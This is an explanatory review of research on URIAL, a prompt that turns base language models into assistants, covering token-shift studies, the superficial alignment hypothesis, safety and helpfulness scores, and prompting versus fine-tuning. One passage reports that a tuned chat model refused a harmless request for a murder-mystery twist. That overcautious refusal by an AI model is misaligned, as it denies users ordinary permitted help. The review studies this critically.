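The table gives the results for Llama-2-7b and its tuned version, Llama-2-7b-chat, over 1,000 questions. The last column applies them to an answer of 300 tokens:

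| Rank in the base model's list | Share of tokens | Tokens in a 300-token answer |
|---|---|---|
| First | 77.7% | 233 |
| Second or third | 14.5% | 44 |
| Fourth or lower | 7.8% | 23 |

The tuned model therefore produced one of the base model's three highest-ranked tokens 92.2 per cent of the time. Lin and colleagues call a token "shifted" if it ranks fourth or lower, because the base model would be unlikely to produce it. Two other pairs of models gave similar results.

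In one example, the tuned model's output names the two men who created Superman and describes them as "comic book artists and writers". After "comic book", the tuned model gives "artists" a probability of 48 per cent and "writers" 45 per cent. The base model gives "writers" 58 per cent and ranks "artists" third, at 13 per cent, so the models differ in which word they favour first rather than in the facts.

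Most shifted tokens are stylistic or related to safety. They include "Hello", "Thank", "However", "sorry", "cannot", and the start of "Remember", which often introduces a closing reminder. Words that carry knowledge are mostly the base model's first choices. In an answer about the smallest breed of dog, these included "Chihuahua" and most of the details about the dog's weight and length.

Shifts are also more common early in an answer. After about five tokens, the tuned model's choice ranks above fifth on average among the base model's predictions, and towards the end the base model's probability for it can approach 1. Given the opening "Thank you for asking! The", the base model could write a fluent answer, which suggests that a prompt might also be enough to produce one.

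### The rules and the three demonstrations

URIAL starts with eight sentences of rules. They explain that users' messages appear under "# Query:" and the assistant's replies under "# Answer:". They describe the assistant as helpful, respectful and honest, and call for detailed, well-structured answers in an engaging tone. They also prohibit harmful content, including anything racist, dangerous or illegal, and let the assistant decline to discuss some controversial topics.

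Lin and colleagues adapted this text from the one Meta recommends for Llama-2-chat. They added the requirements about detail, structure and tone, and left out two sentences about honesty. Those sentences tell the assistant to explain the problem when a question makes no sense, and not to share false information when it doesn't know the answer. URIAL still prohibits "fake" content, but none of its demonstrations shows the assistant admitting uncertainty.

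The HHH prompt has nearly the opposite emphasis. Its assistant expresses doubt repeatedly, while its rules text never mentions harm.

URIAL's three demonstrations are:

| User's message | Assistant's reply |
|---|---|
| How to torture a friend who stole the user's money | Sympathises, declines, and suggests talking to someone trusted or reporting a crime |
| How a detective can get a confession without violating a suspect's rights | Lists six lawful techniques and warns against coercion |
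| Common types of renewable energy | Lists five types, with details of each |

The researchers wrote a longer reply to the first message, rather than a bare refusal, to show concern for the user and offer alternatives to revenge. The detective question is a role-play that sounds slightly dubious but has a legitimate answer, so it shows the assistant helping with a sensitive subject.

The whole prompt is 1,011 tokens (671 words) long, about a seventh the length of the HHH prompt. Because it is the same for every user, software can process it once and store the result.

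### Restyling a plain answer

A plain answer to the renewable-energy question, of the kind common in older training data, is "Solar energy, wind energy, hydropower, geothermal energy, biomass energy." Lin and colleagues kept all five types and changed the answer in these ways:

- It opens with a greeting and turns the question into a statement that introduces the list.
- Each type of energy becomes a numbered item, with its name, a colon and an explanation.
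- A closing paragraph draws the items together and offers further help.

These additions contain many of the words that shifted in the token comparison, such as greetings and list numbers. The new version also adds facts, for instance that solar panels have no moving parts and that biomass can be turned into fuel. If a model copies this pattern, its answers will be more informative and more polite.

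In a sample conversation about a Bloody Mary, the base model Llama-2-7b copied the style too closely, greeting the user with "Hello!" in three of its four replies. It also suggested beef broth as a type of tomato juice. But when the user just thanked it, it replied in one line with no list, so it wasn't copying the format blindly.

### Scores on ordinary and harmful requests

The test set contained 800 ordinary requests and 200 harmful ones. Half of the harmful requests came from red-teaming data that Ganguli and colleagues collected at Anthropic, and the rest from a collection called MaliciousInstruct. GPT-4 scored the ordinary replies for helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement. ChatGPT scored the replies to harmful requests for safety. On the safety scale, 1 means a reply promotes harm or gives dangerous instructions, and 5 means it doesn't go along with the malicious intent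 at all.

The results for Llama-2-7b were:

| Model and input | Safety | Helpfulness | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, bare template | 1.57 | 3.05 | 162 |
| Base, plain examples | 1.97 | 3.32 | 87 |
| Base, retrieved examples | 2.17 | 3.98 | 157 |
| Base, URIAL with three examples | 4.29 | 4.22 | 200 |
| Base, URIAL with eight examples | 4.97 | 4.08 | 179 |
| Tuned (Llama-2-7b-chat) | 5.00 | 4.10 | 247 |

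Software chose the retrieved examples from about 800,000 question-and-answer pairs, picking those with questions most similar to the user's without selecting for safe answers. These examples made the model much more helpful than the plain examples did, but hardly any safer.

The difference between averages of 4.29 and 4.97 can look small. If every reply scored either 1 or 5, those averages would mean that 18 per cent and 1 per cent of replies were unsafe, compared with 86 per cent for the bare template. Replies also get scores in between, so these percentages are only a guide.

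Unlike the plain examples, URIAL has a list of rules, restyled answers and a demonstration of a refusal, so these scores can't show how much each contributed.

The eight-example version adds one example each on maths, coding, poetry, a procedure and safety. With Llama-2-7b, it raised the safety score by 0.68 points but lowered helpfulness by 0.14, and the other scores fell slightly too. The second safety example is the most likely reason for the gain, though the researchers didn't report adding it alone. They recommend three examples because the prompt is shorter and the scores are more balanced. For an application where a harmful answer could have serious consequences, the eight-example version looks like the better choice on these figures.

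With the two stronger base models, URIAL scored higher than the tuned versions. These are averages over all six scores:

| Base model | With URIAL | Tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Mistral-7b | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama-2-70b | 4.74 | 4.67 |

Lin and colleagues also had people compare URIAL's answers to 100 requests with those of the tuned models. For Mistral, people called 71 per cent of the comparisons ties, preferred URIAL in 20 per cent and preferred the tuned version in 9 per cent. The results for Llama-2-70b were similar. Replacing the three demonstrations with three others only changed Mistral's average score from 4.63 to 4.64.

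### How far to trust the scores

People approved of 94 per cent of GPT-4's explanations in a sample, and their preferences between answers agreed with the automatic scores 88 per cent of the time. That is fairly reassuring, but one published example suggests GPT-4 can score a well-presented answer too highly.

A user asks for a creative twist for a murder mystery. Llama-2-70b-chat refuses because murder mysteries might cause harm or discomfort, which is absurd for such a harmless request. The base model with URIAL offers ten twists, and GPT-4 gives the answer 5 out of 5 for all five qualities. But five of the twists differ only in whether the killer was previously considered a victim, a witness, a suspect, a red herring or a minor character, and revealing a suspect as the killer is hardly a twist. The answer is far better than a refusal, but it doesn't deserve full marks for depth.

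Each harmful request in the safety tests was a fixed message, so a safety score of 4.97 doesn't mean that URIAL would have withstood Anthropic's crowdworkers.

Lin and colleagues found that the open models, including those with URIAL, were weaker than OpenAI's at coding, maths and science. They expect coding, maths and work with interactive agents to need further training, and they don't present URIAL as a general replacement for tuning.

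### Safe answers without an example of a refusal

The researchers also tested Llama-2-70b with the rules text and only the renewable-energy demonstration. This version is 543 tokens long and contains no refusal. The model scored 4.88 for safety with it, almost as high as the 4.96 it scored with the full prompt. It therefore did not need an example of a refusal to answer most of the harmful requests safely.

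The rules text probably accounted for most of the effect, since a model can learn very little about handling a dangerous request from a demonstration that lists energy sources. The demonstration may still have helped by showing the model what an answer looks like. The contribution of each is uncertain because the researchers reported no score for the rules text alone.

This result weakens the idea that the HHH prompt failed under red teaming because it has no refusals, since the shortened URIAL prompt has none either. The more important difference may be that URIAL's rules prohibit harmful content. The comparison is loose because the two prompts were evaluated on different base models and with different tests.

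Llama-2-7b has no single-demonstration score. A smaller model might need an example of a refusal in its prompt, particularly since Llama-2-7b scored only 4.29 even with the full prompt.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

URIAL extends the superficial alignment hypothesis, proposed in *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023). The hypothesis is that a model learns almost all of its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment, the later training that makes it an assistant, teaches it "which subdistribution of formats" to use with people. If that's right, a fairly small set of examples should be enough to turn a base model into a good assistant.

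To test this, they fine-tuned LLaMA, a base model with 65 billion parameters, on 1,000 carefully chosen examples. Most came from question-and-answer sites, wikiHow and Reddit, and the researchers wrote 200 themselves. They kept the style of the answers uniform and made the questions as varied as possible. On 300 test prompts, people rated the resulting model's answer as good as GPT-4's or better 43 per cent of the time. Against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback, the figure was 65 per cent.

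The evidence for harmlessness was weaker. The training set contained 13 examples in which the assistant partly or fully rejected a harmful request. The model responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. It was more likely to respond unsafely when that intent was implicit. Ten prompts are too few for a precise failure rate, but this is a poor result for a quality that users should be able to rely on.

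Unlike *LIMA*, URIAL does not change the model's weights. If three demonstrations and some rules can produce similar behaviour, the base model must already have most of the necessary abilities. Lin and colleagues regard their token comparison as direct evidence for the hypothesis and URIAL's scores as further support.

### What the token comparison shows

The comparison shows that base and tuned models would mostly choose the same next token when given the same answer so far, which fits the claim that the facts come from pretraining. But the base model always continues from the tuned model's text, even where it would have written something else. If disagreements were spread evenly, a base model writing alone would match about 3.5 tokens on average before choosing a different one. Since disagreements cluster near the start, it would probably diverge sooner, and the rest of the two answers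 could have little in common.

The inputs also differed slightly. The tuned model's input included Meta's rules text, while the base model's input contained only a question template. Some of the shifted words may therefore come from the rules text rather than from tuning.

A few shifted tokens can also matter a great deal. When a user asks for help with a crime, the word "cannot" near the start of a reply may determine whether the model refuses or gives instructions, so counting it as one shifted token among 300 greatly understates its effect.

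*Sparse but Critical* (2026), by the Qwen Pilot Team at Alibaba, measured this kind of effect in maths. It compared a base model with versions trained by reinforcement learning to solve problems with checkable answers. The trained versions' token probabilities were almost identical to the base model's at more than 83 per cent of positions for one version and more than 98 per cent for another. Replacing a small fraction of the tokens in the base model's text with the trained model's choices gradually recovered the gains from training, and a similarly small number of replacements in the other direction brought the trained model's performance back down to the base model's level.

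These results also partly support the hypothesis. Training mostly moved probability between words to which the base model already gave high probability, and rarely introduced new ones. So the base model may already have had most of the ability to solve the problems, even though it often failed to use it.

A low share of shifted tokens doesn't prove that a model learned nothing. *ADEPT* (2025) applies the same ranking method to models after continued pretraining, which is meant to add knowledge of a subject. After full continued pretraining on mathematical text, only 4.4 per cent of tokens had shifted, a smaller share than Lin and colleagues found for a chat model, although the test questions were different.

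Shifted words are not always a matter of style, and which words the ranking method finds evidently depends on what the training was for. In *The Imitation Game* (2026), training on example answers shifted 5.5 per cent of tokens, many of them related to formatting and description. Reinforcement learning shifted far fewer, mostly words important for computation and reasoning.

### Objections to the hypothesis

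*The Superficial Alignment Hypothesis is probably false*, an early online forum post, argues that the *LIMA* results count against the claim that a few examples are enough, because the results are so sparse and include no standard benchmarks.

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, supplied such tests. They fine-tuned models from the Llama and Mistral families on increasing numbers of examples and found that accuracy P followed a power law in the number of examples D:

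P ∝ D^(1/b)

If b were 5, for example, ten times as many examples would multiply accuracy by about 1.6. The models learned the required format from about 100 examples, but their reasoning kept improving with more. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a few examples can teach a model everything that tuning can.

The researchers also gave one copy of Llama-3-8b the 1,000 *LIMA* examples and other copies 1,000 examples of the task being tested. GPT-4o then chose the better answer:

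| Task and training examples | Correct answers | Preferred by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| School maths, *LIMA* | 14.7% | 84.4% |
| School maths, maths | 46.5% | 0.24% |
| Multi-step questions, *LIMA* | 21% | 20% |
| Multi-step questions, same task | 36% | 57% |

In maths, the judge overwhelmingly preferred the chatty model that was usually wrong. The same bias could have affected URIAL's results, since its demonstrations aim at the same pleasant style and GPT-4, a related model, scored the responses. The risk may be smaller for URIAL because GPT-4 rated factual accuracy separately, but it did so without an answer key.

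Raghavendra and colleagues then tested whether tuning helps a model use facts it never saw in pretraining. They wrote questions about 100 recent news events and put the relevant fact in the prompt. Some questions needed a further step, such as naming the father of the singer with the most streamed song of 2023. The base model got 34 per cent of these right. It got 48 per cent after training on the *LIMA* examples, and 71 per cent after training on multi-step reasoning examples, which contained none of the new facts.

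These figures partly support both sides. Learning to behave like an assistant added 14 points without any training in this kind of reasoning, so some of the base model's failures were superficial. Training in reasoning added another 23 points, which style alone doesn't easily explain.

In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) accept that URIAL and *LIMA* achieve alignment by superficial means to some degree, but argue that this doesn't establish how much of alignment is superficial. They define superficial knowledge as whatever a base model can gain from changes to its final output layer alone. They found that reasoning tasks such as school maths needed more than superficial knowledge.

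### Drawing out abilities or creating them

In Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, Nathan Lambert (2025) rejects the hypothesis but keeps much of its reasoning. He argues that later training mostly extracts and amplifies useful behaviour the base model already has. That can still change far more than style. For example, with reinforcement learning on a few thousand maths problems, a base model can learn to write out long chains of reasoning and do better on many other tests. Lambert admits it's hard to know when a skill is entirely new. In *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, Li and Liu (2026) likewise consider it too coarse to treat training on examples as imitation and reinforcement learning as discovery.

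Part of this dispute comes from the vagueness of words such as "knowledge" and "format". Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replace them with a length in bits. For a task T, a required score δ and a model with weights θ, they define:

C(T at δ | θ) = length of the shortest program that uses θ and scores at least δ on T

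The hypothesis is then that, for many difficult tasks, a very short program is enough once it has access to a pretrained model. The program can be a prompt, a set of training examples or a change to the weights. The researchers compress each prompt with the model itself, so a token with probability p takes about log₂(1/p) bits. A token with a probability of one half takes one bit, and a one-in-a-thousand token takes about ten.

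Nobody can compute the shortest program, so the reported lengths are upper limits. Without adaptation, the three base models solved between 2.6 and 29.6 per cent of school maths problems. A program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) raised the score of the largest, Olmo3-32B, to 72.2 per cent. URIAL-style prompts and plain demonstrations did best among the shortest programs, but their gains were modest. The best scores on a test of precise instruction-following required more than a megabyte, over 2,000 times the size of the short maths program.

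These figures largely reconcile the two sides. A few hundred bytes can bring out much of what a base model can do, as the hypothesis predicts, but the last part of the improvement may need far more, as Raghavendra and colleagues found. On this view, tuning shortens the program a model needs to get close to its best score. In Vergara-Browne and colleagues' tests, the base model Olmo3-7B needed about 5 million bits to reach its best maths score, whereas programs longer than about 10,000 bits barely helped the tuned version. The tuned models had already seen training data for both tests, which could explain part of this difference.

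The main experiments covered maths, translation and instruction-following, so the study doesn't establish how much information a base model needs to refuse harmful requests reliably. The researchers suggest applying their measure to dangerous abilities to find out how much easier a harmful task becomes for someone who has a model's weights.

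## Which parts of the prompt matter, and how it compares with fine-tuning

Lin and colleagues mostly evaluated URIAL as a whole, on their own test set. Zhao and colleagues examined the effects of its individual parts using MT-Bench, which has 80 questions in eight categories, including coding, maths, role-play and writing. The model answers each question and then a follow-up, and GPT-4 scores both answers.

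The version of URIAL printed in the paper, which differs from the one with the refusal, has demonstrations on renewable energy, a school maths problem and how to deep-fry a turkey. Its rules text calls for well-structured, comprehensive answers and doesn't mention harm.

### Decoding settings

A model supplies probabilities, and the decoding settings determine how the software picks a token from them. A temperature of T changes the probability pᵢ of token i to:

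qᵢ = pᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T)

A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, and lower temperatures make the most probable tokens even more likely. At 0, the software always picks the most probable token. Top-p sampling keeps only the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. A repetition penalty makes tokens less likely if they have already appeared.

The URIAL experiments used a temperature of 0 and a repetition penalty of 1.15. These settings brought the bare Mistral-7B-v0.2 within 0.4 points of its score with URIAL on first questions. When Zhao and colleagues varied temperature and top-p, temperature had the most influence on the bare model. With URIAL, nearly every combination gave similar scores, except when both settings were 1, which let the software pick any token, however improbable. The tuned version of Mistral did about equally well across all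 the combinations.

An example with invented numbers may explain why a bare model is so sensitive to sampling settings. Suppose that at each step, 1 per cent of the probability goes to tokens that would derail the answer, for instance by starting a new question. At a temperature of 1, the model would avoid all such tokens in only 13 per cent of 200-token answers (0.99²⁰⁰). At a temperature of 0, it would pick one only if it was the most probable token. Demonstrations and tuning presumably both make such tokens less likely, so the settings matter less.

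The decoding settings don't explain all of URIAL's effect. Zhao and colleagues also used AlpacaEval 2.0, in which an automatic judge compares a model's answers to 805 requests with those of GPT-4-Turbo and corrects for length. With the same settings, Mistral won 2.9 per cent of these comparisons without URIAL and 8.2 per cent with it. The prompt nearly triples the win rate on AlpacaEval, though it adds little on MT-Bench.

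### Rules text

Zhao and colleagues ran Mistral with every subset of URIAL's three demonstrations, both with and without the rules. Scores on the first question rose as they added demonstrations, but the rules had no clear effect on either question. Someone who only wants helpful answers could apparently leave the rules out.

That doesn't settle what makes a prompt safe. MT-Bench doesn't measure harm, and the rules in this version don't prohibit any. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Can In-Context Alignment Go?*, ran a more relevant test on Llama-2. Their version of URIAL includes the rules against harmful content and the refusal to help torture a friend. GPT-4o scored the replies to 100 ordinary and 100 harmful requests out of 5:

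| Input to the base model | 7B helpfulness | 7B safety | 70B helpfulness | 70B safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 1.61 | 2.12 | 1.89 | 2.16 |
| Role markers | 2.68 | 1.47 | 3.11 | 1.74 |
| Markers and rules | 3.34 | 3.19 | 3.80 | 4.43 |
| Markers and demonstrations | 4.29 | 4.75 | 4.88 | 4.97 |
| All three | 4.05 | 4.97 | 4.93 | 5.00 |

Role markers alone made both models more helpful and less safe, probably because a model that has started answering questions will answer harmful ones too. Adding the rules raised the 70B model's safety score from 1.74 to 4.43 without any demonstrations. This suggests that the rules also accounted for most of the effect of Lin and colleagues' single-demonstration prompt, although the two groups used different judges.

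The rules had less room to improve responses once the prompt included demonstrations. When Huang and colleagues removed the special symbols around each turn, the rules still raised the 7B model's safety score from 4.17 to 5.00. They also made the 7B and 13B models slightly less helpful, but not the 70B model.

Rules without demonstrations can be fragile. When the 70B model received the rules without the special symbols, 161 of its 200 replies were empty because it went straight to writing another "Query:" label. The two smaller models handled the same prompt. The 70B model's average safety score here was 1.55, which is possible only if the judge gave many empty replies low marks. Empty replies are useless but harmless, so a low safety score doesn't always mean that a base model wrote something dangerous.

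### The number of demonstrations

Far more than three demonstrations fit in the context windows of recent base models. Zhao and colleagues sampled demonstrations at random from SkillMix, a collection of 4,000 requests and answers written by GPT-4-Turbo. About 50 fit into Mistral-7B-v0.2's window of 32,000 tokens, and more than 200 into Llama-3.1-8B's window of 128,000.

On MT-Bench, scores for the first question improved until there were somewhere between 10 and 30 demonstrations and then levelled off. With more than 100, Llama's scores began to decline slightly. The win rates on AlpacaEval, in per cent, follow a similar pattern:

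| Random demonstrations | Mistral-7B-v0.2 | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| 1 | 12.0 | 8.7 |
| 3 | 12.5 | 11.6 |
| 10 | 14.9 | 15.1 |
| 20 | 13.2 | 15.2 |
| 50 | 13.8 | 15.5 |

A single random demonstration gave Mistral about three quarters of the largest gain it got from any number of demonstrations, and gave Llama a little under half. This strengthens the suspicion that a baseline with one example conversation, like the one in Anthropic's red-teaming study, already provides much of a prompt's benefit, though the evidence covers only helpfulness.

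In tasks such as translation and classification, models can keep improving with hundreds of examples. Zhao and colleagues conjecture that in open conversation a model quickly picks up the style of the answers, and that further examples provide too weak a signal to help much.

The plateau may also be due to the benchmarks used. On the Bayesian account, later demonstrations may matter only when a user tries to provoke the model, and the prompts in MT-Bench and AlpacaEval don't do this.

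### Choosing the demonstrations

The quality of the demonstrations has a large effect. Three random examples from SkillMix matched URIAL's three on Mistral and beat them on Llama-3.1-8B. Three from Evol-Instruct, a larger collection that Zhao and colleagues consider lower in quality, did worse than URIAL's on both models. Prompt writers can therefore take demonstrations from an existing collection instead of writing them by hand, provided the collection is good.

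Another approach is to choose different demonstrations for each request. Han (2023), in *In-Context Alignment*, did this with the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 base model before URIAL appeared. The candidates were 9,716 requests from the Open Assistant project, each with an answer from GPT-3.5. For every new request, a search model retrieved the most similar old ones, and the software put about nine of them in the prompt with the closest match last. GPT-4 then compared the replies with those of OpenAI's text-davinci-003:

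| Demonstrations | Win rate |
|---|---|
| None | 11.4% |
| About eleven chosen at random | 62.9% |
| About nine retrieved | 78.4% |

Randomly chosen demonstrations produced 51.5 of the 67 points gained, so most of the benefit didn't depend on choosing ones similar to the request. The score without demonstrations may be artificially low, because Han sampled at a temperature of 0.7, and Zhao and colleagues later found that base models without demonstrations are especially sensitive to temperature.

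Retrieval can also bring in conflicting examples. When a user asked for a brutal, foul-mouthed roast, the model sometimes declined politely and sometimes insulted the user at length. The two closest matches in the prompt were requests for a dirty joke and a way to put a curse on someone, both of which GPT-3.5 had refused. The next three were harmless role-play and writing requests with ordinary answers. Han suspects this mixture caused the inconsistency. A fixed prompt such as URIAL avoids the problem because its author can check that the examples agree.

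Zhao and colleagues tried a third method, a greedy search. They added each of 100 SkillMix examples in turn to URIAL as a fourth demonstration and kept the one that produced the highest MT-Bench score. They chose a fifth and a sixth the same way, from fewer candidates. The first addition raised Llama-3.1-8B's score on first questions from 6.95 to 7.61, and the next two raised it to 7.81. Mistral's score rose from 7.00 to 7.52 with the first addition, then fell to 7.43 with the next two.

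Picking the best of 100 candidates on the test itself inflates the result, because the winner may happen to suit those 80 questions. The researchers used GPT-4-Turbo as the judge during the search and GPT-4 for the final scores, which protects against one judge's biases but not against this inflation. On AlpacaEval, which the search did not use, the same additional example raised Llama's score from 7.3 to 8.6 per cent and lowered Mistral's from 8.2 to 7.5. Three random SkillMix examples scored 11.6 and 12.5 per cent, higher than any of the searched prompts. One likely reason is that GPT-4-Turbo wrote the SkillMix answers and is also the opponent in AlpacaEval, so a model that imitates those answers resembles its opponent. Examples found by the search for one model also gave mixed results on others.

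A demonstration that is good for helpfulness can be poor for safety. Huang and colleagues kept URIAL's three questions and replaced the answers with GPT-4's. With the 13B Llama-2, helpfulness rose slightly, from 4.41 to 4.47, while safety fell from 4.95 to 3.84. The new answer to the torture question discourages revenge and gives sensible advice, but it never actually declines. The researchers inserted the sentence "However, I cannot assist with that request" and tested the models again:

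| Answers in the demonstrations | 7B safety | 13B safety | 70B safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| URIAL | 4.97 | 4.95 | 5.00 |
| GPT-4 | 3.50 | 3.84 | 4.92 |
| GPT-4 with the added sentence | 3.88 | 4.36 | 4.93 |

The explicit refusal, a single sentence, recovered about a quarter of the 7B model's loss and nearly half of the 13B model's. Something else about URIAL's answers must account for the rest, perhaps their shorter length, which leaves less room for advice. The refusal made little difference to the 70B model, which suggests that the model could generalise from a disapproving answer to how the assistant would treat other harmful requests.

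### Answers to the wrong questions

*Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022), an influential study of simpler tasks, seemed to support the copying explanation, which predicts that swapping the demonstrations' answers should barely reduce performance. Min, Lyu and colleagues gave language models 16 examples of tasks such as judging whether a text is positive or negative, and replaced the correct labels with random ones. Performance fell by only 0 to 5 percentage points across 12 combinations of model and scoring method.

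Chance doesn't explain the result, even though half of random labels are correct when there are two possible labels. Labels that were always wrong preserved at least 92 per cent of the benefit of demonstrations in three of four set-ups, though performance fell by nearly 10 points in the fourth. The models relied less on correct labels than on seeing which labels were possible, what sort of text to expect, and the fact that each text came with a label. In the models' standard mode, replacing the labels with random English words lowered performance by 5 to 16 points.

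Min and colleagues took this to mean that the models could already do the tasks and used the examples to identify which task was wanted. They found larger losses on some datasets, up to nearly 14 points on financial news. They only guessed that the finding would extend to open-ended writing.

Zhao and colleagues tested that guess and found that it mostly fails. They used the three URIAL demonstrations, and then six, with the additional ones from the greedy search. These are scores for first questions on MT-Bench:

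| Demonstrations | Mistral, three | Llama-3.1-8B, three | Mistral, six | Llama-3.1-8B, six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.52 | 6.25 | 6.52 | 6.25 |
| Questions without answers | 5.90 | 4.48 | 5.53 | 5.10 |
| Answers without questions | 6.94 | 6.83 | 7.02 | 6.98 |
| Each answer moved to the next question | 5.04 | 5.69 | 5.59 | 2.13 |
| Random answers from the same category | 6.24 | 6.26 | 4.63 | 5.49 |
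| Random answers from other categories | 4.13 | 3.73 | 1.50 | 4.36 |
| Correct answers | 6.99 | 6.95 | 7.43 | 7.81 |

Moving the answers around keeps every word of the demonstrations in the prompt, but it makes both models perform worse than with no demonstrations. Llama drops from 6.95 to 5.69 with three examples and from 7.81 to 2.13 with six, close to the minimum score of 1. A model that copied only format and style wouldn't get this much worse.

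Yet the questions add little, since with three examples the answers alone score within 0.12 points of the full demonstrations. Both results fit the explanation that the model infers a writer from the prompt. A series of good answers suggests a competent assistant, even without the questions. A question about frying a turkey followed by a discussion of wind power suggests an assistant that ignores its users, and the model continues accordingly. In a classification task, a wrong label looks like an ordinary mistake by someone doing the same task, so it has much less effect on what should come next.

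This is an interpretation, and the results don't fully fit it. More mismatched examples should be stronger evidence of a bad assistant, but Mistral did slightly better with six rotated answers than with three. In practice, an error that makes an answer irrelevant to its question is far more damaging than the factual slips in the HHH prompt are likely to have been.

### Follow-up questions

URIAL's demonstrations all end after one answer. On MT-Bench's follow-up questions, adding more of them made Mistral worse, and with large numbers of SkillMix examples both models scored lower than they did with no prompt. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the models fixate on the style of a single exchange and fail to adapt to a continuing conversation.

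To test this, they had GPT-4o extend the demonstrations with a follow-up question and an answer:

| Prompt | Mistral, first | Mistral, follow-up | Llama-3.1-8B, first | Llama-3.1-8B, follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.52 | 5.68 | 6.25 | 5.17 |
| URIAL | 6.99 | 5.55 | 6.95 | 5.31 |
| URIAL extended to two turns | 7.18 | 5.68 | 7.31 | 6.44 |
| URIAL and three two-turn SkillMix examples | 7.20 | 6.31 | 7.22 | 6.71 |
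| None, tuned version | 8.06 | 7.21 | 8.27 | 7.73 |

The prompt in the fourth row also used short headings to separate the single exchanges from the longer conversations. The headings improved follow-up answers for both models. Using six two-turn examples instead of three brought no further benefit.

The best of these prompts raised Llama's score on follow-up questions by 1.4 points, so the weakness comes partly from what the demonstrations show. Both models still scored about a point below their tuned versions. The HHH prompt already contained long conversations, which URIAL left out to make its prompt shorter.

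### Prompted and tuned models

OpenAI made an early comparison of this kind. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) introduced InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 tuned on example answers and human preferences. One baseline was plain GPT-3 with a few-shot prompt. To choose the prompt, two of the researchers each spent an hour coming up with their two best candidates. They used the one whose replies had the highest average score from the model that predicted raters' preferences.

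Raters preferred InstructGPT to plain GPT-3 in 85 per cent of comparisons and to prompted GPT-3 in 71 per cent. These results correspond to Elo leads of about 300 and 155 points, so an hour of prompt-writing closed roughly half the gap. GPT-3 fine-tuned only on example answers ranked between prompted GPT-3 and InstructGPT. The test requests came from users of earlier InstructGPT models, which may have put GPT-3 at a disadvantage.

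The prompt also did about as well as fine-tuning GPT-3 on roughly a million examples from either FLAN or T0, two public collections which consist largely of academic tasks such as classification. OpenAI's customers mostly wanted open-ended writing and ideas, so a few relevant examples in a prompt can evidently help as much as a large amount of unsuitable training data.

Fine-tuning made InstructGPT less toxic than GPT-3 only when the prompt also told it to be respectful. When told to be toxic, InstructGPT was much more toxic than GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues had told raters to put helpfulness first during training, and the resulting model followed both kinds of instruction more closely.

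Zhao and colleagues compared URIAL with much more extensively tuned models. These are the MT-Bench scores:

| Model | Prompted, first | Tuned, first | Prompted, follow-up | Tuned, follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 |
| Llama-3-8B | 6.84 | 8.29 | 4.65 | 7.42 |
| Llama-3-70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 8.28 | 8.78 | 7.14 | 8.25 |
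| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

Prompted Llama-3-70B averages 6.40 over both questions, against 8.74 for the tuned version, and GPT-4's base model averages 6.50 against 8.99. Follow-up questions account for about three quarters of the Llama gap and four fifths of the GPT-4 gap. GPT-4 was also the judge, so the scores may be biased towards its own answers.

URIAL beats tuning on first questions only for Llama-2-70B and Mistral-7B-v0.1, both of which Lin and colleagues used in their experiments. Their finding that a prompt can rival tuning therefore holds on this test, but it doesn't extend to most other models. Prompted Llama-3-70B scores lower than prompted Llama-2-70B, though its tuned version is far better. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the best demonstrations vary with a model's pretraining, and that URIAL's suit the older models its creators chose them for. Better tuning must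 also explain some of the change from Llama-2-70B to Llama-3-70B. In coding, Llama-3-70B scores 4.35 with the prompt and 7.85 when tuned, and three more suitable examples seem unlikely to close that gap.

Other tasks give a more mixed picture. Huang and colleagues tested Llama-2-70B on short factual questions, on using software tools, and on obeying instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit. The scores are percentages:

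| Test | Base, no prompt | Base with URIAL | Tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | 42.2 | 34.3 | 29.4 |
| Tool use | – | 46.9 | 41.3 |
| Checkable instructions | 30.9 | 31.1 | 45.5 |

The factual test counted only answers that appeared in the first sentence, so an assistant that opened with a greeting would lose marks for facts it stated correctly later. The lower scores for both methods therefore may not reflect a loss of knowledge. The tool test used only 100 samples, and with the 7B model the tuned version was ahead. The instruction test is stronger evidence, because URIAL made no difference to the 70B model and made the two smaller ones worse than they were with no prompt.

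Llama-3.1-8B, from 2024, is the newest base model in any of these comparisons, so they don't show how well such prompts work on current base models.

### The same examples in the prompt or in training

The methods compared above also used different amounts of data. Zhao and colleagues separated the effect of the method from that of the amount of data by using the same SkillMix examples either as demonstrations or for fine-tuning. They tested both methods with 3 to 250 examples, as far as the context window allowed, and fine-tuning with up to all 4,000.

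With Mistral, prompting and fine-tuning scored almost identically on first questions with up to 50 examples. The prompt had no room for more, while fine-tuning continued to improve as examples were added. With Llama-3.1-8B, prompting was better from 3 to 30 examples, and fine-tuning needed 2,000 or more to match the best prompted score. Prompting is at least as good as fine-tuning for someone who has a few dozen good examples and only needs single answers.

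The result reverses on follow-up questions, where fine-tuning did better than prompting with both models. Fine-tuning improved with more data, even though every training example was a single exchange, while prompting got worse as more examples were added. Training evidently taught the models something they could apply in longer conversations, whereas the prompt held them to the pattern of its examples. The researchers didn't run this comparison with two-turn demonstrations, which would probably have narrowed the gap.

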